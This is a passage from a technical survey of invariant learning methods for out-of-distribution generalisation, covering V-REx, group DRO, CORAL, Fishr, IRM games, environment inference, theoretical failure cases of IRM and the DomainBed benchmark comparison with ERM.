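Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They made three versions of Coloured MNIST in which the training environments also differed in the proportions of the two classes, of particular digits, or of shades of each colour. V-REx beat IRM in all three, but it was not very reliable. In some of the most unbalanced cases, IRM did no better than chance under any of 340 randomly chosen training settings, while V-REx beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three versions.

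### The lowest worst-environment risk

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) holds nothing constant. It minimises the highest risk among the training environments, or among smaller groups within the data:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f)$$

In the regression example, the noisier environment's risk is always at least as high as the other's, so group DRO returns the regression fitted to the noisier environment alone, which gives $X_2$ a weight of 20/21. Some variants subtract a baseline from each risk to stop noisy environments from dominating. These variants still only reweight the training environments, and in this example every reweighting gives $X_2$ a weight between 10/11 and 20/21.

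Krueger and colleagues also describe a version of REx that extends group DRO by allowing negative weights:

$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}} \ \sum_{e} \lambda_e R^e(f)$$

Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ gives group DRO. With $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, the weights on the two training risks in the regression example become 2 and −1, and the weighted sum equals the risk in a hypothetical environment with $\sigma^2 = 30$. The predictor's coefficient on $X_2$ rises to 30/31. Extrapolation fails here because the training environments differ only in the amount of noise, so extrapolating from them gives an environment with more noise, never one where $X_2$ is a million.

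Group DRO has worked better when the training data include some cases that break the spurious correlation. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land, and treated each combination of bird and background as a group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land, but these were enough for reweighting to work with.

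Even then group DRO barely helps by default, because a large network can fit every training picture. When it does, the training loss is close to zero in every group, so there is nothing left to rebalance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore penalized large network weights much more strongly than usual, which prevented a perfect fit. Test accuracy on the worst group was then 84.6%, compared with 60.0% for ERM with ordinary settings and 21.3% for ERM with the same strong penalty. For a language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, the stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early did, giving a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

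### Equal feature distributions

An older family of methods requires the features themselves to have the same distribution in every environment:

$$P(\Phi(X^e)) = P(\Phi(X^{e'})) \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to guess the environment from the features, and the representation learns to make those guesses fail. CORAL is simpler and compares only the covariance matrices of the features. For two environments $A$ and $B$, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, write its penalty as

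$$\big\|\mathrm{Cov}(\Phi(X^A)) - \mathrm{Cov}(\Phi(X^B))\big\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices.

In the regression example, the variance of $X_1$ differs between the environments, so $X_1$ fails the test. Only a constant feature passes, because the variance of every other linear feature also increases with $\sigma^2$. Arjovsky and colleagues call this the wrong type of invariance. The variance of a cause can change without changing how the target depends on it.

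On Coloured MNIST, matching the features has the opposite problem of accepting the spurious feature. About half the images are red in every environment, so the method has no reason to discard colour, even though colour's link with the label changes. A conditional version, which compares features only among examples with the same label, would detect that change. But it does worse in the regression example. If the noise is normally distributed, the variance of $X_1$ given $Y$ is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other, while the variance of $X_2$ given $Y$ is 1 in both, so the conditional version would keep $X_2$ and drop $X_1$.

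### Equal gradient statistics

Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, compares gradients. For every training example, one can calculate how the loss would change with each of the network's weights. Let $v_e$ be the vector of variances of these gradients within environment $e$, with one entry per weight, and let $\bar v$ be the average of the $v_e$. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \|v_e - \bar v\|^2$$

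The variance of the gradients approximates the curvature of the loss. If the curvature differs between two environments, a small change in the weights may be harmless in one but raise the loss significantly in the other. Ramé and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has not found a shared mechanism. To save memory, they often compute the gradients only for the final layer.

Fishr is closely related to V-REx. With squared error, the gradient with respect to a constant term is twice the prediction error, up to sign, so equal gradient variances imply equal risks if the errors average zero. Ramé and colleagues prove a similar result for the corresponding part of their penalty. As this relationship suggests, Fishr also fails in the regression example. The table compares the two simple rules under each criterion, assuming normally distributed noise and, for Fishr, gradients with respect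 to $a$, $b$ and a constant term.

| Quantity to minimise | Predict $Y$ by $X_1$ | Predict $Y$ by $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 gradient penalty | 0 | 8 |
| V-REx variance of risks | 25 | 0 |
| Group DRO highest risk | 20 | 1 |
| CORAL penalty | 100 | 400 |
| Fishr penalty | 3.7 million | 2,000 |

CORAL ranks $X_1$ above $X_2$, but it ranks a constant above both. The comparison somewhat favors IRM, since Arjovsky and colleagues designed the example to motivate it.

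### Invariance as the equilibrium of a game

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep IRM's definition of invariance and change the way of reaching it. Each training environment has its own classifier $w^e$ on top of a shared representation, and the predictor uses their average:

$$w^{\text{av}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} w^e$$

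The environments are the players in a game. Each adjusts only its own classifier to minimise the risk of the averaged predictor on that environment's data. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its risk by changing its classifier while the others keep theirs.

The equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. If some classifier $w'$ would do better than the current average in environment $e$, the player for $e$ can choose $|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|\,w'$ minus the sum of the other players' classifiers, which makes the average equal to $w'$. At an equilibrium, the average must therefore already be optimal in every environment. This argument, unlike IRMv1, does not require linear classifiers.

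In the regression example, if the representation keeps only $X_1$, both players do best when the average weight is 1, and any pair of weights with that average is an equilibrium. If it keeps both inputs, there is no equilibrium, because one player does best when the average weight on $X_2$ is 10/11 and the other when it is 20/21. When they take turns, the average alternates between these two values while the players' own weights drift apart without limit.

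Something similar happened when Ahuja and colleagues trained a predictor by having the environments take turns, which isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in this kind of game. On a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the predictor relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly did. They stopped training when accuracy was at a low point in the cycle.

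One of the two variants proposed by Ahuja and colleagues does not train the representation and passes on the whole image. They prove that this variant can recover every invariant predictor available from an invertible representation. But an invertible representation also keeps colour, and no classifier with access to both digit and colour is optimal in both environments of Coloured MNIST, because colour is more reliable in one than in the other. This variant probably succeeds more because of the stopping rule than because of the equilibrium theorem. On Coloured MNIST its test accuracy was 59.9%, against 62.8% for IRM, and on the clothing images it was 69.3%, against 55.3%. Its results also varied less between runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 5.8 points, against 9.6 and 12.4 for IRM. Sonar and colleagues use the same game to train policies.

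### Inferring the environments

Apart from group DRO with hand-made groups, all these methods require a label for the environment each example came from, and often nobody has recorded one. Creager and colleagues proposed environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) to reconstruct the environments from the data. EIIL first trains an ordinary ERM model, then splits the data so that the features this model relies on look unstable, and applies an invariance method to the split.

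Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this cannot work in general from inputs and labels alone. Their example has two yes-or-no features and equal amounts of data from two environments. In one world, $X_1$ is the stable feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time, while $X_2$ agrees with it 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. In the other world, $X_2$ is stable at 85%, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second. Pooling the data makes the two worlds indistinguishable. In each, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only $X_1$ agrees in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Any method that picks the stable feature in one world therefore picks the unstable one in the other.

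The first world is Coloured MNIST, with the digit as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. For the second world, Lin and colleagues made colour the stable feature and the digit the spurious one. EIIL had a test accuracy of 67.2% in the first world and 17.8% in the second, while IRM with the true environment labels reached 66.4% and 84.7%. The ERM model relies mainly on colour in both worlds, so EIIL discards colour in both, which is correct only in the first.

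EIIL therefore depends on an assumption, namely that ERM will pick up the spurious feature. ZIN replaces this with side information $Z$ about each example, such as the date or place of recording. A function $\rho$ of $Z$ assigns each example to $K$ environments, possibly in fractions, and the training objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

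Here $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the loss weighted by how much of each example belongs to environment $k$. The bracket is how much the loss in environment $k$ would fall with its own final rule $w_k$, so it is zero when the shared rule $w$ is already optimal there. The maximisation searches for the division that makes the current features look least stable, and the minimisation searches for features that are stable under any such division.

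Lin and colleagues prove that this finds the invariant features under certain conditions on $Z$, and show that those conditions are also necessary. Some conditions are needed because, if $Z$ contained the label and the digit, $\rho$ could put all the mislabelled digits into one environment, and even the digit would look unstable. And if the strength of the spurious correlation is unrelated to $Z$, no division based on $Z$ will expose it, so recording dates are useful only if the correlation changes over time. Somebody still has to know enough about the data to choose a suitable $Z$.

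### Total variation

The total variation of a function measures how much it changes over its whole domain. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, interpret the IRMv1 penalty as a squared form of total variation, $\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_w R|^2]$, where the final rule $w$ varies with the environment. The interpretation assumes that the features are uncorrelated with the environment, so the environment affects the risk only through $w$. Training is supposed to produce such features, so the interpretation fits a successfully trained model better than one that is still learning.

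Lai and Wang then propose using the absolute size of the slope instead:

$$\min_\Phi\ \mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\Phi)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)|]\big)^2$$

In image processing, the absolute form favours functions that are flat except for sudden jumps, and the hope is that it will likewise make the risk flat across environments. But with a finite number of environments, both penalties are zero for exactly the same predictors, those for which the slope is zero in every environment. They differ only in how heavily they penalize violations. Slopes of 0.1 and −0.1 in two environments give a penalty of 0.01 under both forms. Slopes of 0 and 0.2 give 0.02 under the squared form but still 0.01 under the absolute form. The absolute form is therefore milder when one environment accounts for most of the violation.

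The 2025 version makes a bigger change. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the fixed number $\lambda$ with a small neural network $\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)$. Its inputs are the parameters of the representation, and $\Psi$ stands for its own parameters:

$$\min_\Phi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\Phi)] + \max_\Psi\ \lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\big(\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)|]\big)^2 \Big\}$$

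Training alternates between lowering the whole objective through $\Phi$ and raising the penalty through $\Psi$. The slope does not depend on $\Psi$, so the second step can only increase $\lambda$, and the penalty keeps getting stronger as long as any violation remains. Wang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges if step $k$ has length $1/k^p$ with $p > 1$. This guarantee is weak because these step lengths have a finite sum, so the parameters must converge even if they have not reached a good solution.

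They tested the method on seven data sets. These are the mean test accuracies, in per cent, on the four classification tasks for which they supplied environment labels. The first column of results is for ordinary IRM.

| Data set | Squared, fixed $\lambda$ | Absolute, fixed $\lambda$ | Squared, learned $\lambda$ | Absolute, learned $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
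| CelebA (smiling faces) | 76.3 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| Landcover (satellite data) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| Adult (income) | 82.6 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning $\lambda$, which added between 1.1 and 2.5 points. Switching from the squared to the absolute penalty at a fixed $\lambda$ changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.2 points. The pattern is clearer without environment labels. On the simulated data, ZIN had an accuracy of 79.2%, which fell to 75.6% with the absolute penalty and rose to 89.2% with the squared penalty and a learned $\lambda$. The gains over other invariance methods are consistent but mostly modest. Wang and colleagues did not include ERM in the comparison, so the results do not show how much any of these methods improves on ordinary training.

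## When invariance in training carries over, and when it does not

Training can enforce invariance only in the environments that supply its data, but the aim is low error in every environment that matters. IRM therefore relies on the claim that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across the rest. Arjovsky and colleagues prove this for linear models when the training environments are numerous and varied enough. Later papers construct cases where the claim fails, and some add conditions under which it holds.

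### How many environments a linear model needs

In Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, the target obeys the same equation in every environment:

$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e$$

The noise has mean 0 and is independent of the stable features $Z_1^e$, which are not directly observed. The input $X^e$ consists of $d$ numbers, each a linear mixture of $Z_1^e$ and other features $Z_2^e$ that may correlate with the noise in any way. Some linear map recovers $Z_1^e$ from the input, so some ideal weights $v^*$ satisfy $v^{*\top}X^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e$.

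Take a representation $\Phi$ that keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs, with a final rule that is optimal in every training environment. Let $v$ be the weights that the whole predictor puts on the raw inputs. For squared error, optimality in environment $e$ means that

$$\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[X^eX^{e\top}\big](v-v^*) - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e\varepsilon^e\big]\Big) = 0$$

The vector in the large brackets therefore lies in the space of directions that $\Phi$ discards, which has only $d-r$ dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that, for any $v$ other than $v^*$, the bracketed vectors from the different training environments span more than $d-r$ dimensions. That space could not contain them all, so $v$ must equal $v^*$. This predictor uses only the stable features and is invariant wherever the equation for $Y$ holds.

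This assumption, linear general position, comes with a minimum number of environments:

$$|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}| > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

A representation that keeps more of the input needs fewer environments. For an image of 784 pixels, the formula requires more than 1,567 environments if $r = 1$ and more than 784 if $r = 28$. The formula can greatly overestimate the number needed. In the simulations with ten causes and ten effects, it requires more than 12 environments for a representation that keeps the ten causes, but IRMv1 came close to the true weights with three. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that in such problems, even two different environments are enough to ensure that only the causal features can satisfy the invariance condition.

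The environments must also differ in the right way. Two random halves of one data set have the same distribution, so the second half adds no information about invariance. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable produces different environments, but it may destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear general position fails only for a set of covariance matrices with measure zero. This is less reassuring in practice, because real environments are not random draws and often share an instrument or a supplier. A researcher can count the environments and measure how they differ, but has to assume that the equation for $Y$ also holds in other environments.

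### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, gives an exact threshold for a classification problem with unlimited data. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The invariant features are normally distributed around $y\mu_c$ with variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. Another $d_e$ environmental features are normally distributed around $y\mu_e$ with variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The input is a linear mixture of the invariant and environmental features.

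With more than $d_e$ training environments, any linear representation that meets IRM's constraint with a nonzero final rule does not use the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are $d_e$ environments or fewer and their means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also meets the constraint and has lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM then selects the wrong predictor even with perfect optimisation.

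For example, suppose there is one invariant feature, with mean $y$ and variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. Predicting from this feature alone is right 84.1% of the time. Two environmental features also have variance 1. Their means are $2y$ and $y$ in the first training environment, and $y$ and $2y$ in the second. Each environmental feature's relationship to the label therefore changes between environments. Given the first feature alone, the log-odds of the label are four times the feature in the first environment and twice the feature in the second. But the sum of the two features has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so the log-odds given the sum are three times the sum in both.

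A predictor that uses only this sum meets IRM's constraint and is right 98.3% of the time in training. Adding the invariant feature raises accuracy to 99.0%. If both environmental means change sign in a new environment, the first predictor's accuracy falls to 1.7% and the second's to 6.8%. A third training environment in which both means are $y$ would show that the sum is not stable, since the log-odds there are only twice the sum. No other combination of the two features is stable in all three environments.

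The general construction uses a direction $p$ with $p^\top\mu_e = \sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$, where $\tilde\mu$ is the same number in every training environment. This gives one equation per environment in $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than environmental features. The best coefficient on $p^\top z_e$ is then $2\tilde\mu$ in every training environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor with no invariant features makes fewer errors than the invariant one in each environment where $\sigma_e\tilde\mu > \|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$, unless the labels are very unbalanced. Their numerical examples suggest that this can remain possible until the number of environments is on the order of $d_e$ minus the number of invariant features.

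Similar failures affect V-REx and other alternatives to IRM. The threshold is also hard to use, because the environmental features are hidden and nobody knows how many there are. Images probably have far more of these features than there are training environments.

### What the gradient condition lets through

Even the exact version of IRM fails in the examples so far. Kamath and colleagues found a problem specific to its linear version, on which IRMv1 is based. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ differs from the label in 10% of cases. The colour bit $X_2$ differs from the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

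The table gives each predictor's output when the digit bit is 1. Flipping the signs of both bits flips the sign of the output. The loss is half the squared error.

| Predictor | Output, colour bit 1 | Output, colour bit −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear final rule | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
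| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version relies on colour even more than ERM does. To see why, call the two outputs $a$ and $b$. In an environment where colour is wrong with probability $\beta$, the gradient condition is

$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1+0.8\beta) = a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1)$$

Both sides of the condition are linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(a,b)$ that satisfies it at two values of $\beta$ satisfies it at all of them, and adding more environments rules out no solutions. One family of solutions has $a = b$, with both equal to 0 or both equal to 0.8. The other has $a + b = 1.25$, with values 0.96 and 0.29 in either order. Full IRM excludes this second family, because the average label when both bits are 1 is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. The second family does satisfy the gradient condition, and the solution in the table has the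 lowest training loss of all solutions that do, as long as colour is wrong in less than about 28% of training cases. Raising $\lambda$ in IRMv1 moves the solution from the ERM row towards this one, so a stronger invariance penalty makes the predictor depend more on colour.

The original Coloured MNIST does not have this problem, at least for squared error. With 25% label noise, the second family would need $a + b = 2$, and the resulting quadratic has no real solution. By the same algebra, the extra solutions appear only if label noise is below 14.6%. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure for the logistic loss with 5% label noise. The effect was milder with real networks on coloured digits, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss in the two-bit example's setting.

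In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya trace the failure to the form of the condition. For squared error and a predictor with output $o$, a zero gradient means that $\mathbb{E}_e[oY] = \mathbb{E}_e[o^2]$. The right-hand side can itself vary between environments, so equality in each one does not make anything constant across them. Their alternative, MRI, reverses IRM's condition and requires the average output for each label, $\mathbb{E}_e[o \mid Y]$, to be constant. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that

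$$\mathbb{E}_e[oY] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[oY] \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

In the two-bit example, $\mathbb{E}_e[oY]$ is the right-hand side of the earlier equation, $a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1)$. It stays constant as $\beta$ changes only if $a = b$, so the false solutions disappear. For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all $d_s$ spurious features if there are more than $d_s$ environments in general position. The threshold is the same as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, but the result doesn't require normal distributions or binary labels.

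MRI-v1 requires the distributions of the label and of the invariant features to be the same in every environment. A researcher can check the first condition by comparing labels across the training environments. The second is harder to check because the invariant features are what the method is trying to find. The regression example with noise variances of 10 and 20 violates both conditions. For the rule $o = aX_1 + bX_2$, $\mathbb{E}_e[oY] = (a+2b)\sigma^2$, which is the same in both environments only if $a = -2b$. MRI-v1 therefore rejects the causal rule that IRM finds, and the best rule it allows always predicts 0, because every rule with $a = -2b$ is uncorrelated with $Y$.

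### The constant predictor and other poor choices

The useless constant predictor from the regression example is invariant whenever the average label is the same in every environment. The linear theorems exclude it by requiring a representation of nonzero rank or a nonzero final rule. IRM avoids it only if a better invariant predictor exists, and with a finite sample there may be none.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments in which the digit gives the wrong label 25% of the time and colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact frequencies, IRM finds the digit rule. They then changed the frequencies slightly, as random sampling would, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% for the digit and 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2% for colour. With these frequencies, the linear version of IRM returned the constant 0. IRMv1 tolerates small violations of invariance at moderate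 values of $\lambda$, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and too large a value produces the constant 0 again. Huh and Baidya saw this in image experiments, where IRMv1 often ended with a cross-entropy of 0.69, the score for giving both labels a probability of one half.

Even with perfect data, full IRM can select the wrong invariant predictor for some sets of training environments. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each predict the label by the same rule in every environment, $0.3x_1$ or $0.3x_2$, but no invariant predictor can use both. The first rule always has a loss of 0.47. The second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second rule, whose loss approaches 0.50 in the worst environments,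 no better than always predicting 0.

The second rule's loss varies because $x_2$ is zero more often in some environments than in others. Requiring the joint distribution of features and labels to stay constant would select the first rule. But this stricter condition can reject good predictors, and no predictor meets it if the label proportions change.

### When IRM has an advantage over ERM

This does not make ERM the better choice in general. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data ERM and IRM need under different types of shift.

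Under covariate shift, the environments differ in how often each input occurs, but the average label for a given input is the same everywhere. ERM and IRM then have the same target. Let $|\mathcal{H}|$ be the number of candidate predictors and $L$ a bound on the loss. To get within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough for ERM to have

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

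examples. For IRM the 2 becomes a 4, and a second requirement, which does not depend on $|\mathcal{H}|$, matters little when there are many candidates. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the change from 2 to 4 adds about 4% to the amount of data.

If the input contains effects of the label, or if a hidden variable influences both the label and some of the inputs, ERM converges to the wrong rule. For linear models, IRM converges to the right one, but halving the distance to the ideal weights takes about sixteen times as much data. This guarantee assumes a stronger form of linear general position with $r = 1$, which requires at least $2d$ environments.

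Experiments with versions of Coloured MNIST mostly followed this pattern. IRM and ERM did about equally well under covariate shift, but IRM did much better when colour was an effect of the label. When a hidden variable linked colour and label, IRM's test error was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, and ERM's was 70%.

In principle, one can tell which case applies by comparing the average label for the same input across training environments. This is practical when the input is a few yes-or-no variables, but not when it is a photograph, because hardly any photograph occurs twice. Researchers then have to reason from how the labels arose. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that people usually label a picture by looking at the object, so the background adds no information about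 the label once the object's shape is known.

Both ERM and IRM can fail even with such fully informative features. Suppose the label equals an invariant bit $x_{\text{inv}}$, either 0 or 1, and a spurious bit $x_{\text{spu}}$ agrees with it most of the time. A linear classifier computes $w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu}}$ and predicts 1 if the total is at least half the sum of the weights. With weights of 1 and 0.9, it classifies all four combinations correctly, so it makes no errors in any training environment and meets IRM's constraint. Its reliance on the spurious bit would cause no errors even in infinitely many environments, as long as both features stay 0 or 1. But if the spurious feature takes the value −1 in a new environment, an input with $x_{\text{inv}} = 1$ gets a total of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.95, and the classifier wrongly predicts 0.

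The proposed remedy is an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. The total takes two values if $w_{\text{spu}}$ is zero and four otherwise. When the two values of the invariant bit are equally common and the spurious bit agrees with it 90% of the time, the total's entropy is 1 bit with two values and 1.47 bits with four, so the bottleneck favours the rule that ignores the spurious bit. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM with an information bottleneck constraint works for linear classification whether the invariant features determine the label fully or only in part. If they determine it only in part, the bottleneck is not enough without IRM's constraint.

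The proof also assumes that the training data include all the values of the invariant features that will occur later. Without this coverage, no algorithm can guarantee success at linear classification. If there is a gap between the two classes in training, many boundaries fit into it, and the data do not determine which one produced the labels. Linear regression does not need this assumption, because a line known over a short range is known everywhere. Coverage concerns hidden features and future data, so a training set alone cannot confirm it. Comparing new inputs with old ones after deployment is at best an indirect check.

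### Non-linear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues could not find a non-linear counterpart to linear general position. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues extend the guarantee to targets that are polynomials of the stable features, but the required number of environments grows like $d^p$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial. An input of 784 pixels and a polynomial of degree 2 would require on the order of 600,000 environments.

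Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear result is more discouraging. Their construction draws a ball around each cluster of environmental features in the training data, large enough to contain almost all of it. Inside the balls, the representation passes on only the invariant features. Outside them it passes on everything, and the final rule is the one that ERM would learn. If the environmental features have variance 1, the fraction of training points outside the balls is at most

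$$\exp\left(-\frac{d_e\min\{\kappa-1,(\kappa-1)^2\}}{8}\right)$$

where $\kappa > 1$ sets the size of the balls. For 1,000 environmental features and $\kappa = 1.5$, this is about 3 in 100 trillion. On any realistic training set the predictor is therefore indistinguishable from the ideal invariant one, and IRM's penalty, which shrinks with the square of this fraction, is practically zero.

In a new environment, most points may lie outside the balls. Suppose there are ten training environments, and the new clusters are about four times as far from every training cluster's centre as a typical training point is from the centre of its own cluster. The predictor then gives the same answers as ERM on at least 99.95% of the new points. If the environmental features are also reversed strongly enough, more than 97% of the answers are wrong. Training environments that cover the whole range of possibilities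 would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or group DRO to do just as well then.

The proof shows only that such a predictor exists. Training may not find one, since there is no obvious reason why a network would learn a representation that switches so sharply at the edge of its data. Even so, the result rules out a general guarantee based on a low IRM objective alone, so any positive theorem has to restrict either the representation or the environments.

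Kamath and colleagues suppose that each environment corresponds to a value of some parameter $\theta$, such as how often colour indicates the wrong label. If inputs and labels have finitely many possible values, and the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, so that their behaviour on any short interval determines them everywhere, then for almost any two environments, a predictor that meets full IRM's invariance condition in both meets it in all the others. Continuity in $\theta$ is not enough. In one of their examples, every environment with $\theta$ between 0 and 1/4 shares an invariance that breaks down at higher values. For continuous inputs, or for the linear version of IRM, the proof requires infinitely many environments. That the probabilities are analytic is an assumption about how the world produces environments, and no finite data set can test it.

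*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead restricts the hidden features. Its method, iCaRL, first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that infers a few hidden variables from each input, here with the label and the environment as additional inputs. It then looks for the direct causes of the label among these variables, using the fact that two causes become more dependent on each other once the label is known. Finally, it fits a predictor to the causes alone. Because the label of a new input is unknown, iCaRL infers that input's hidden variables by searching for values that would reproduce the input.

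The method can recover the hidden variables, up to their order and a separate non-linear transformation of each, under two conditions. Their distribution given the label and the environment must belong to the exponential family, a broad class of distributions, and the combinations of label and environment must be varied enough. For $n$ hidden variables, the theorem requires at least $2n+1$ combinations, so ten variables and a yes-or-no label require at least eleven environments. Lu and colleagues also assume that there are no other hidden influences, that different hidden values would produce different inputs if there were no noise, and that hidden values produce inputs in the same way in every environment. Researchers can count the combinations but mostly cannot check the other assumptions. If all the assumptions hold and data is unlimited, the predictor has the lowest possible worst-case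 risk.

The experiments are less convincing than the theorem. In a simulation where $X_1$ determines $Y$ exactly and a random neural network scrambles the inputs, iCaRL had a mean squared test error of 28, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But all three did worse than always predicting 0, which would have had an error of about 1 because $Y$ had a variance of 1 in every environment. When the inputs were unscrambled or only linearly mixed, ERM and IRM had test errors of 0.00, while iCaRL's was about 1.

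## How invariant methods fare on benchmarks

The theorems don't show how useful invariance is on real data, and early experiments were hard to compare because each paper used its own networks, data sets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine methods under identical conditions and found that none clearly beat ERM. Later work has mostly been about explaining this result.

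### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods on DomainBed, their suite of seven image data sets. These include Coloured MNIST, Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, and PACS, whose four environments are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. For each data set, the researchers held out one environment for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this for every environment. They tuned every method by trying 20 randomly chosen settings per test environment. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

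The table shows test accuracy in per cent for three ways of choosing among the 20 settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all seven data sets | IRM, all seven data sets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
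| Examples from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Most of IRM's deficit in the first row comes from one data set, DomainNet, where its accuracy was 35.7% and ERM's was 41.2%. The Coloured MNIST figures are averages over three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for the environment with reversed colours.

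ERM also beat the best published results on four of the data sets, scoring 85.7% on PACS, for example, against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to a larger network, careful tuning, more training data in one case, and strong data augmentation (altering the training pictures at random). Their augmentation included shifting the colours and turning some pictures grey, which discourages a network from relying on colour. Augmentation is therefore another way to make a predictor ignore a nuisance factor, provided somebody already knows the factor. They did not use it on the two data sets of digits, where it would have given the network the invariance being tested. They add that rival methods might overtake ERM again if they used the same techniques.

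### Choosing the penalty weight

On Coloured MNIST, the ranking depends on how the settings are chosen. IRM and ERM are level in the first row of the table, but IRM is almost 12 points ahead in the third. IRM's accuracy is 18 points higher in the third row than in the first, although the candidate settings are drawn in the same way for both.

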